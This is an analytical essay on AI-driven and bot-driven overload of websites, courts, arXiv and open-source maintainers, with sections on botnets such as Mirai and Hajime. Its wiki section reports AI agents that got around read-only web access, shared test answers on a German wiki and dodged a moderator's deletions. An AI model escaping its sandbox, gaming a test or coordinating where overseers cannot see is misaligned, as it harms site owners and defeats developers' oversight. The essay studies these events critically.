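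These scrapers have not taken the site down. In a separate post during a heavy wave, Ryabitsev wrote that they were using about a third of processor capacity without overwhelming the systems. He called his estimate of 7 million bot requests a day a "guesstimate" because the bots look and act like real browsers.

Smaller sites have less capacity to spare. SourceHut (2026) was still reporting outages from crawlers in August 2026. It also complained that software projects written mainly by AI tend to run wasteful automatic builds and submit changes very often. This load resembles overload by AI agents more closely than crawling does, because it comes from AI tools doing work for a customer.

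### How much traffic is automated

*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5 per cent of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in June 2026. "Bot" here means any automated program, including the crawlers that search engines have used for decades. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) describes bots as having passed the halfway mark for the first time, and attributes this to "agent traffic". But bots already had a majority in the company's own review of 2025, as reported by PPC Land. Non-AI bots made 47.9 per cent of page requests, Google's main crawler 4.5, AI bots 4.2 and people 43.5. The human share was also below half on 2 December 2025, at 47 per cent, according to Search Engine Journal. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, conceded that the data were "a bit messy", Tom's Hardware reports.

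Other companies' estimates differ. The French technology group Thales puts bots at 53 per cent of traffic in 2026 and thinks they overtook people in 2023. *The Agentic Web Index* from Known Agents, based on more than 5,000 websites, puts them at 35 per cent of visits. It classes 28 per cent of bot traffic as AI-related, which would be about a tenth of all visits.

One reason for the gap is that each company sees only its own customers' websites. They also count different things, since a single visit can involve many requests. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent may set off about 20 searches, so one person's question can be counted as a burst of bot traffic. Detection is also unreliable, because it misses bots that imitate people and mistakes some people for bots. Known Agents finds that bots obey robots.txt, the file in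 which a site lists what crawlers may fetch, 98.5 per cent of the time, yet administrators complain that crawlers ignore it. This is probably because the sample misses most crawlers disguised as browsers.

Like the companies that publish figures on DDoS attacks, these companies all sell products that address the problem they describe. Thales sells bot protection, and Known Agents sells tools for tracking and blocking bots. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) says that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of automated traffic and, in the same summary, offers site owners tools to identify, refuse or charge them.

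AI agents still account for very little of this traffic. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, another seller of bot protection, counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026. DataDome counts crawlers as AI agents, and two of Meta's crawlers made half of the requests. Agentic browsers, which are AI agents that operate a web browser for a user, made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. Meta's new agent, Muse, made a third of the September requests, although it became fully available only on September 22.

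The September total is less than 1 per cent of an average month's AI requests in that quarter. It averages about 1.9 million requests a day across DataDome's whole network, roughly a third of what git.kernel.org receives for its commit pages alone. The total excludes requests from any agents that DataDome failed to recognise.

However, HUMAN Security, which also sells bot protection, reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 per cent in a year, against 597 per cent for scrapers. If DataDome's September figure grew at the agents' rate for another year, it would reach about 4.6 billion requests a month, more than half of all the AI traffic DataDome counts now. Growth from such a small base rarely continues at the same pace, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast. For now, the outages at open-source projects are mainly evidence about crawlers.

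### Does wanting an answer restrain the sender?

For the target, an unintended flood can be just like a DDoS attack. Wisconsin's engineers mistook one for an attack, and Schubert called the AI crawlers "literally a DDoS on the entire internet". But a DDoS attacker succeeds when the target goes down, while a crawler gets no pages from a site that is down. Its operator therefore has a reason to slow down, or to accept a less resource-intensive way of getting the same data. The makers of a faulty product don't benefit from the flood either. Netgear joined a review team with its victim and helped look for a solution.

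But this reason can be very weak when the harm falls on someone else. The owners of the Netgear routers noticed nothing. Netgear lost nothing from the flood until Plonka threatened it with publicity, though it later gave the university $375,000.

Crawler operators can be careless even when a more efficient method is available. Anyone can clone the Linux repository, downloading its whole history at once, which takes about 200 seconds of the server's processor time. Fetching the same commits page by page takes about 5,000 times as much. It is also more work for the scraper, which has to make 1.48 million requests and solve puzzles. Ryabitsev blames companies that will spend whatever it takes to win the AI race. Mueller gave a less damning explanation in a discussion of the Wikimedia article, suggesting that operators probably prefer one tool that works on every website to a special one for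 each. If so, the waste makes sense for the operator, because a programmer's time costs more than the extra requests.

In the same discussion, a Wikipedia editor objected that Wikimedia was partly to blame because for over a decade it had offered no bulk download of its images and other media. Anyone who wanted a large collection had to fetch the files one by one. Mueller accepted that a bulk download could help researchers and developers, but replied that bots were also scraping material that Wikimedia already offered in bulk. Bulk downloads reduce the load only if those sending the requests look for them.

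Having many senders weakens the restraint further. Suppose ten crawlers each send 5 requests a second to a server with a capacity of 100, and ordinary users send another 50, so the server is at its limit. If one crawler cuts its rate to 4, the mean time per request falls to one second. That crawler now gets a fifth fewer pages, while the other nine get faster responses without slowing down, and any of them can undo the improvement by sending one more request a second. Even a careful operator therefore has little reason to slow down first. Ryabitsev has compared "overscraping" to overfishing and overgrazing, which have the same structure.

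The objection largely holds for crawlers, because their operators' interest in a working website has not been enough to protect it. It may hold somewhat less for AI agents. An operator collecting training data can keep its copy of a page and may not care if the site fails afterwards, but an agent booking a train ticket needs the site to work until the booking is complete. Still, each agent is one of many, and its user sees only whether their own booking succeeded.

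Concern for reputation could supply some of the missing restraint, but only if the target knows who the sender is. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visiting scraper different made-up facts. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and traced the facts in the answers back to the scrapers that had fetched them. Many of the chatbots got their information through scrapers that posed as ordinary browsers, and some switched between several false identities. Plonka could find Netgear's executives because two colleagues had found a brand name on a box. At git.kernel.org, by contrast, a typical scraper address makes three to five requests and never appears again, so by the time Ryabitsev recognises it, blocking it is useless and he has nobody to contact.

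## When the overloaded resource is people's time

Crawlers use up processors and network links, but AI can also flood people with work. A court, a benefits office or a team of software maintainers can process only so many requests a week, and delays rise steeply near that limit, much as they do on a server. Many public offices run close to the limit, and the effort of applying has kept demand below it.

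Suppose 1,000 people a week receive a decision from a benefits office that they could appeal. Only 100 do, because appealing means spending an evening reading the regulations and writing a difficult letter. If a chatbot reduces the work to ten minutes and another 100 people appeal, the office has twice as many appeals to deal with. Nobody has attacked the office, and some of the new appeals will be justified.

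### More requests and longer ones

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) gives the most thorough account of this problem. Hammond and Chan also worked on the report that compares swarms of AI agents to DDoS attacks. The paper defines agentic flooding of a government service as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents interacting with the service and that substantially strains it. "Government services" includes benefits, courts, public consultations and freedom-of-information requests.

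Their definition of an AI agent includes ordinary chatbots, on the grounds that these usually have tools such as web search. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint and then sends it in themselves can therefore contribute to agentic flooding.

AI can make it easier for applicants to learn the rules, fill in the forms and put up with the bureaucracy. Demand for a service often rises when it becomes easier to request. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services, which led to 33 per cent more reports. Companies that file claims for other people in return for a share of the payout also have a reason to use AI, since cheaper filing makes smaller claims profitable.

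Schmitz and colleagues call an increase in the number of requests "quantitative flooding" and an increase in the complexity of each request "qualitative flooding". When both happen, their effects multiply. An office that receives 100 letters a week and spends an hour on each needs 100 hours of staff time. If it receives 30 per cent more letters, or if each letter takes 30 per cent longer, it needs 130 hours. If both happen, it needs 169 hours.

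### Eighty-four cases out of 2,288 candidates

To find real cases, Schmitz and colleagues searched across 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, immigration and justice. For each combination of country and area, a language model with web search suggested services that might be experiencing a flood, which produced 2,288 suggestions in total. Language models then gathered details and reviewed the records, and Schmitz checked every case before it entered the dataset.

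Each case had to meet three conditions: AI could plausibly make the service easier to use, there was evidence of a matching change in demand, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed that change to AI. 84 cases from 11 countries met all three, less than 4% of the candidates.

Requests became more numerous in 50 of the 84 cases (60 per cent) and more complex in 76 (90 per cent). Both happened in 42 cases, so only eight involved an increase in number alone. In 87 per cent of cases, the cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text from a language model. People almost always handled the other steps themselves, and Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own.

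The 90 per cent figure may partly reflect what officials can notice. A clerk who reads a rambling letter full of legal citations may suspect a chatbot, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that floods of short forms filled in by agents may be missing from their data.

Schmitz and colleagues also state that the dataset cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. It contains no services where demand stayed normal, and only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, some of which begin to rise before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They argue that any explanation other than AI would require many officials and outside observers to have made the same mistake independently. But officials in different countries read the same news about AI and could easily settle on the same explanation, which weakens this argument.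 Agreement about AI's role was also a condition for entering the dataset, so it can't be counted as a finding.

### Claims in German and American courts

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, are among the more serious cases. Some of these courts attribute most of a 55 per cent rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

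Figures for whole states show a smaller increase. According to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), the social courts of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, received 66,308 claims in 2025, 9.3 per cent more than in 2024. They had received 89,384 in 2018, after a one-year rise of 15 per cent, long before ChatGPT was released. In the state of Hesse, claims and other proceedings rose by almost 20 per cent in 2025 after years of decline, and the state's social court system reports that the increase continued into early 2026 (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026).

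Sozialgericht Duisburg, a social court in North Rhine-Westphalia, had a sudden rise in urgent cases in 2025, especially in the second half of the year. In the court's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), its president writes that much points to AI as the main reason. Yet the backlog grew by only 4.4 per cent, and the average length of proceedings fell from 14.8 months to 13.65. If that average covers cases finished in 2025, many of them began before the rise, so the effect on waiting times may not be visible yet.

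The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a study of 4.5 million civil lawsuits in US federal courts. For two decades, people without a lawyer brought about 11 per cent of cases, but in the 2025 fiscal year their share reached 16.8 per cent. If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed the same, the number without one would have risen by about 63 per cent. One complaint in five now contains AI-generated text. A jump after two stable decades is better evidence of AI's influence than a one-year rise at a German court, although something else may have contributed.

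### Which services are exposed, and what governments did

In the worst-affected services in the dataset, either a successful request is worth money to the applicant or the office must process it by law. These services' main protection against too many requests was the difficulty of applying.

Schmitz and colleagues build these observations into a risk matrix with 13 factors. Five concern the likelihood of a flood: how capable agents are, how widely available they are, how easily they can use the service's website, how much effort an application takes, and how much a successful one is worth. The other eight concern severity, including how much of the work software can handle without staff, whether the law requires an answer to every request, and whether the budget assumes that many eligible people will never apply.

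A civil claim is vulnerable on most of these factors. A tax return can also be complicated and worth money, but if each citizen can file only one a year, agents cannot add many. The matrix is an untested checklist, since Schmitz and colleagues based it largely on theory and earlier surges in demand, and did not place their own cases in it.

Governments responded explicitly to AI in 56 per cent of the cases, mostly with small measures. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools, for example to sort public comments in Britain or to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 they made applying harder. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. In another 13 they redesigned part of the service, such as when South Korea added a way to check whether case numbers cited in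 court documents are genuine.

The strain so far has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for more money, but they think services are unlikely to collapse because governments can quickly make applying harder. They write that the responses so far "appear effective", but acknowledge that they did not try to measure success. Earlier research gives more support to their warning that such measures can do harm. Obstacles deter poor people and those who struggle with computers more than others, so an office can get its workload back to normal by losing the applicants who most need its help. More staff or a simpler service would avoid this, but a redesign can take years, and a government that waits until applications surge will probably not have time for one.

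### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Outside government, the same problem has reached arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check whether each submission is suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement on arXiv's blog, reports that monthly submissions about doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

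Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. On 1 October 2026, arXiv set a formal limit of two papers a month per submitter, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap.

arXiv had already tried narrower restrictions, which Gault (2026) lists in an article for 404 Media, a technology news site. In late 2025 it stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for submitting AI slop, meaning careless AI-generated work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault's readers in a statement why a general limit was needed.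 A fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers, and everyone else's could be delayed by days or weeks.

Submissions still rose after the limit took effect, reaching a record 42,152 in October, 4.4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth over the previous two years had averaged about 2.8 per cent a month, so the limit did not visibly slow it. One month is too short to judge the limit's effect, and the number might have been higher without it.

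The limit may also be easy to get round. It applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), a blogger who writes about astronomy, expected large collaborations to take turns submitting. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them. If much of the growth comes from people who used to write one paper a year and now write four, a limit of two a month does not affect them. The limit could still achieve what Dietterich wanted, a fairer division of the moderators' time, even while the total number of submissions goes up.

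The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, arguing that the amount of science published each month now depends on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people do. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The objection has force for a researcher who has three good papers in October and must hold one back through no fault of their own. But a shortage of moderators' time was already slowing publication before the limit, causing the delays that Dietterich described.

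### Better bug reports, and more work

Maintainers of open-source software faced a different version of the problem in 2026, because AI-written security reports became much better. The best-documented case is curl, a program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. When an outsider reports a possible vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, someone on curl's small security team has to check the claim, judge how serious it is and, if it is true, arrange a fix and write a public warning.

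Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, has published figures on these reports for several years.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, one batch | 45 at once | 11% |

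In 2025, many reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. curl first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had. Bans didn't help much either, because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities, and the number of reports fell for a while.

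The number of reports to curl rose again in March, even without bounty payments, and the new reports were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend in an informal poll. By October, Stenberg had stopped using the word "slop" for AI reports. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) says that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of reports curl had recently received involved AI to some extent. People who still think AI bug reports are mostly fabricated are relying on experience from 2025, at least for curl.

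The improvement made the reports harder to manage. The team received twice as many, and the share that described real vulnerabilities at least tripled, so it had at least six times as many vulnerabilities to deal with. According to Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer. By the middle of the year, the team was receiving more than one a day. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife had told him she was worried about his working hours. In October, about ten a day arrived for several days in a row.

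His slides also include a cost comparison from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in wages, about 400 times as much as the scan. If an outsider ran such a scan and submitted every finding, this would be amplification in the same sense as in a DDoS attack. In practice, reporters select what they send, and maintainers can use AI to help sort the reports, so the usual ratio is probably much lower.

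In November, Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had signed up for, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports had found a real problem. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The low share of vulnerabilities partly reflects curl's stricter standards. Stenberg passed the reports on to colleagues over several days to soften the impact, much as a network engineer would smooth out a burst of traffic.

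curl's main response has been to share the work. Since 26 October, outsiders have had to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. In Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he concedes that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. The project also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That restricts a related flood of AI-assisted code, but does nothing about vulnerability reports.

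### When refusing a request does harm

The DDoS model fits these cases in that each letter, paper or bug report is harmless by itself and the harm comes from the total number. But the usual remedy for a flood, dropping enough requests to get below capacity, works much less well when people are entitled to an answer.

Filtering out a botnet's packets does not harm legitimate users, but a filter that removed nine in ten AI-written claims from a social court would also remove claims from people who have a right to a decision, some of whom would have won. NRV (2026), an association of German judges, points out that German courts have to examine AI-generated submissions carefully too, even if other claimants have to wait longer as a result. The association suggests helping people file online, which might lead to clearer claims without turning anyone away.

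Whether a request was made with AI is also a poor guide to whether it deserves an answer. Many of the worthless reports curl received in 2025 were made with AI, and so were all of the mostly accurate ones it received in the autumn of 2026. The team considered dismissing every low-severity vulnerability but decided against it because the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities allows appeals, so a real flaw that curl refused to list would come back through someone else.

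Dropping requests does less harm when only their content matters. The dataset includes public consultations in Germany and Japan where officials dismissed responses in batches. If 10,000 people send the same comment on an energy plan, an official can learn the argument by reading it once, though they may still want to count how many people agree. Dropping 10,000 identical benefit claims would do more harm, because each comes from a different person with different circumstances.

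Limits on the number of requests also don't restrict their length. A judge who spent two minutes on each page of a 4,000-page filing would need 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. A rule of one claim per person would not reduce that work. arXiv's limit has the same weakness, since it counts a long, dense paper the same as a short one. A page limit would help, but it would force some claimants to leave out evidence they need. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* only asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own voice, and Stenberg was still complaining about overlong reports in November.

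People also take far longer than servers to clear a backlog. A server that receives too many requests for a minute may need another minute to catch up. North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts ended 2025 with 84,702 unresolved claims, after resolving 62,755 during the year. At that rate, they would need 16 months to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another claim.

A few of the government cases look much more like attacks. Schmitz and colleagues found organised campaigns that submitted bulk freedom-of-information requests or challenges to voter rolls in the United States. In a voter-roll challenge, someone asks election officials to check whether a named person should still be on the list. With AI, a small group can draft many such challenges, and wasting officials' time may be part of the aim.

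Even then, officials cannot simply discard the challenges as they would packets from a botnet. Some may concern people who have moved away, but an official who rushes through the pile may remove someone who is entitled to vote. The attack would then damage the accuracy of the roll as well as the office's ability to do its work. Officials who can trace the challenges to one organiser at least know whom to hold responsible, whereas a court with thousands of separate claimants, most of them acting in good faith, has no such person to find.

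## Who directs the machines: botnets and groups of AI agents

A botnet has an operator who picks the target and orders the attack, whereas thousands of people who each ask a chatbot for help with a claim have no leader. Groups of AI agents can fall anywhere between the two. In one well-documented case from 2026, agents from a single company spent weeks posting messages on an obscure website, and nobody at the company appears to have told them to.

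### How Mirai took over 600,000 devices

Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016, consisted mainly of security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, used its source code and seven months of network data to work out how it spread:

1. An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted remote logins.
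2. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, drawn at random from a list of 62. Many were factory settings that owners had never changed.
3. If a pair worked, Mirai sent the device's address and login to a report server.
4. A separate program, the loader, logged in, checked what kind of processor the device had and installed a matching copy of Mirai.
5. The new copy hid itself, shut down any rival malware and began searching for more devices while it waited for orders from a command server.

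To start an attack, the operator gave the command server a target, a type of flood and a duration, and the server passed these on to the bots.

Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, after a new version began breaking into home routers through a software flaw instead of guessing passwords. The devices were weak, but on 21 September they sent 623 gigabits a second at the website of Brian Krebs, a security journalist. If 200,000 to 300,000 of them took part, each had to send only 2 or 3 megabits a second.

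The operator chose the target but did not fully control who was harmed. On 21 October, Mirai flooded Dyn, a company that ran DNS servers for other businesses, and people had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services such as PlayStation, which also used Dyn's servers.

By then Mirai had more than one operator. Someone had published its source code on 30 September, and other people used it to build their own botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. Some operators attacked each other. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 command servers' addresses.

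### Peer-to-peer command, rented botnets and volunteers

A central command server is a weak point, because taking it offline stops the bots from getting new orders. Hajime, a botnet that infected many of the same devices as Mirai, has no such server. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues (2019) explain that Hajime uses the public directory through which users of the file-sharing system BitTorrent find each other. At midnight, each bot calculates a key from a file name and the date, and looks it up in the directory. The directory returns the addresses of other bots that have that day's file. The file lists the current versions of Hajime's software, and the bot downloads any new ones from other bots.

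Someone still controls Hajime, since the list carries a digital signature that should stop outsiders from issuing their own orders. But anyone can use the directory to look up the bots. Herwig and colleagues did so every 16 minutes for four months and found about 95,000 active bots at the peak. By 2019 Hajime had not attacked anyone, and some people suspected that a well-meaning hacker had built it.

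The person who picks the target need not have built the botnet. According to Yoachimik and Pacheco, Aisuru, the botnet behind the record floods of 2025, has one to four million devices, and distributors rent out "chunks" of it for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. In the third quarter of that year, Cloudflare stopped about 14 very large Aisuru attacks a day. Infected devices in American homes sent out so much traffic that they disrupted internet providers that were not targets.

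Some people lend their computers to an attack on purpose. In December 2010, supporters of Anonymous, a loose movement of online activists, flooded the websites of PayPal, Visa and MasterCard, which had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. Volunteers installed a program called Low Orbit Ion Cannon. They could type in a target or switch on a "Hive Mind" mode, in which the program took its target from a chat channel run by the organisers.

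A volunteer who dislikes a target can leave, and the police can frighten volunteers off. Conrad's post for the security company Netscout, *DDoS-for-Hire and the Evolving Use of AI*, describes a police operation in July 2025 against a pro-Russian group that recruits volunteers for its attacks. The authorities warned more than 1,100 contributors that they might be committing a crime.

### What changes when the machines are AI agents

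AI agents usually run on computers that someone pays for. The cameras and routers that Mirai infected had far too little memory to run a capable language model, though an agent could use such devices to relay its requests and hide their origin. A cloud company that rents out a computer knows which account is using it and can switch it off, so a defender has someone to contact even if the customer signed up with false details.

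Each step an agent takes also costs money. If an agent uses 2,000 tokens to decide on each request, at $5 per million tokens, each request costs one cent. About 4 per cent of the HTTP floods that Cloudflare saw in the third quarter of 2025 exceeded a million requests a second. At that price, agents would need to spend $10,000 a second to match them, while an attacker can rent part of Aisuru for a few thousand dollars at most. An agent can avoid this cost by writing a simple program that repeats one request, but then the program sends the flood and the agent directs it, as a botnet's operator does.

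Agents also choose their own actions. A Mirai bot tried ten passwords and moved on, and it attacked only the targets its command server gave it. An agent starts with a goal and picks websites, tools and methods as it goes, so the person who started it may not know which sites it will visit. Arresting or persuading that person may come too late to protect those sites.

Finally, copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, even if they exchange no messages. They learned from the same data and have the same internal settings, so they give similar answers to similar instructions, with some random variation. People can also coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone they could not communicate with, and many chose Grand Central Station. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point.

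AI agents can flood a website without anyone directing them to, simply by making the same choice. Suppose 5,000 agents need an exchange rate that 100 websites publish. If each agent picks a site at random, a typical site gets about 50 visits. If 60 per cent of the agents pick the same site because it is their shared model's most likely answer, that site gets 3,000. When the agents all start within the same few seconds, a small site may go down. The police have no command server to seize, and none of the users has done anything unusual.

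### The agents on the German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers. It had received only about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May 2026. The agents were taking a timed test that involved looking things up on the web, and they left each other answers to finish in time. They were supposed to have read-only access to the web but had found a way around that restriction.

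*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline. A moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. On 19 June, they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. They stopped on 22 June, then resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

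The agents posted about 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The number of names is only a rough guide to the number of agents, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

The wiki worked as a kind of peer-to-peer command system with no one in charge. Any agent could post a tip, and any other could follow or ignore it. Unlike Hajime's bots, the agents had no signature to check, so they couldn't verify who had written a tip. In principle, the moderator could have posted false answers or sent the agents to the wrong page.

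The agents made 13,000 edits in a week, or one every 47 seconds, which is far too slow to overload a server. But if the moderator needed ten seconds to undo each edit, undoing a week's edits would take 36 hours. The agents also altered someone else's website, which is harm to integrity, and the researchers found attempts to tamper with the site itself. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) reports that an outside security researcher called this attempted hacking, while OpenAI disagreed.

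The same agents came closer to flooding a website at Vanderbilt University, where they requested one news page tens of thousands of times, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). But even 50,000 requests in a single day would average less than one per second, and Nolan mentions no outage.

### How researchers found the agents and traced them to OpenAI

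Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the posts in late August. After the attack on Hugging Face, the four researchers had wanted to know whether other AI agents had left traces on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted access might still be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it listed the software behind DseWiki second. The moderator had deleted many pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

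They had several reasons to think the agents were OpenAI's. About half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OAIResearchMar26". This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can choose such a name. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies.

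Stronger evidence came from the timing of visits by computers with OpenAI addresses. They visited the wiki on 21 and 22 June, just as the activity stopped, according to the timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A prankster could have invented the names and rented computers from Azure, but could hardly have arranged visits from inside OpenAI.

OpenAI settled the question on 5 September, the day after the researchers published their report, by acknowledging that its agents had used wikis as message boards. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) also reports that the company described such behaviour as misalignment, which means an AI system acting in ways its developers did not intend. Some later articles still describe the agents as "believed to be" OpenAI's, but that caution is unnecessary for the German wiki.

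Attribution is much less certain for other sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and that the volunteers have not linked most of the new sites to any company.

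Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. noze's blog post *Agents coordinating without being told to* explains it as a focal point. Kimi's answer gives this some support, because Kimi is another company's model and it named the same wiki software near the top of its list. But many websites run that software, so the agents still had to settle on one of them. Willison suggests that agents that used the wiki may have scored better on the test, in which case training would have made later versions more likely to go there. Or a few agents may have found it by chance and left links on other sites. The case shows that agents can gather without an organiser, but these other possible explanations make it only weak evidence that copies of a model will pick the same place without communicating.

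Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, raises the concern that message boards like this could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own. The wiki messages do not show agents with such goals. The researchers describe agents that were intensely focused on passing their test and treated moderators, time limits and restrictions as obstacles.

### Are AI agents running DDoS attacks?

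An AI agent would be more useful to an attacker as the operator of a botnet than as one of its machines. It could search for vulnerable devices, write the malware, choose a type of flood and switch to another when the defender adapts. One agent could do this for a whole botnet, so the cost of running the agent would be negligible per request.

The evidence that this already happens is thin. The most concrete example in Conrad's post is a program, advertised on a criminal forum in January 2025, that searched for devices with a particular flaw. Its author recommended it for building botnets and said that ChatGPT had helped to improve it. Even if this is true, a person still had to run the program and decide whom to attack.

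Much of the other evidence consists of advertisements and online discussion. Criminals sell language models that lack safety restrictions, but the security company Trend Micro examined an expensive one and found that advertised features were missing. Another company found a 219 per cent increase in mentions of malicious AI tools on the criminal sites it monitors, but mentions reflect interest in the tools more than use of them.

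Conrad goes well beyond this evidence when he writes that AI-enhanced attacks "now analyze defensive responses in real time". He describes no attack in which an AI system did so, and he concedes that no single statistic can be attributed solely to AI. Netscout's own counts do not suggest a sudden change either. They rose by at most 14 per cent, from more than 8 million DDoS attacks in the first half of 2025 to just over 9.1 million in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare's count grew much faster, but a count of attacks does not show who or what planned them.

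Qrator Labs, which also sells DDoS protection, recorded an attack in 2025 by a botnet of 5.76 million devices, about 25 times as many as the 227,000 in the largest botnet it had seen the year before. ITPro's *Cyber experts have been warning about AI-powered DDoS attacks* (2025) quotes its chief technology officer, Andrey Leskin, who says that there were always plenty of vulnerable devices and that AI now lets attackers find and capture them much faster.

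There are several reasons to doubt this explanation:

- Botnets grew very quickly before attackers had language models. Mirai went from nothing to at least 200,000 devices in two months with a list of passwords. Hajime doubled in size almost as soon as its operator added one new way of breaking into routers, in March 2018.
- Qrator compared the largest botnets it saw in two different years, which need not have anything to do with each other. The figure for 2024 was also low. Mirai had been more than twice as large eight years earlier.
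- Qrator itself offers another cause. It attributes the shift of botnets towards countries such as Brazil and Vietnam to a surge of poorly protected devices there. If so, attackers had more devices to capture, whatever tools they used.
- The number of devices may be too high. Home internet addresses change often, so one device can appear under many. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses, although the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. ITPro does not explain how Qrator counted, and the company had been tracking the botnet for six months, long enough for many addresses to change.

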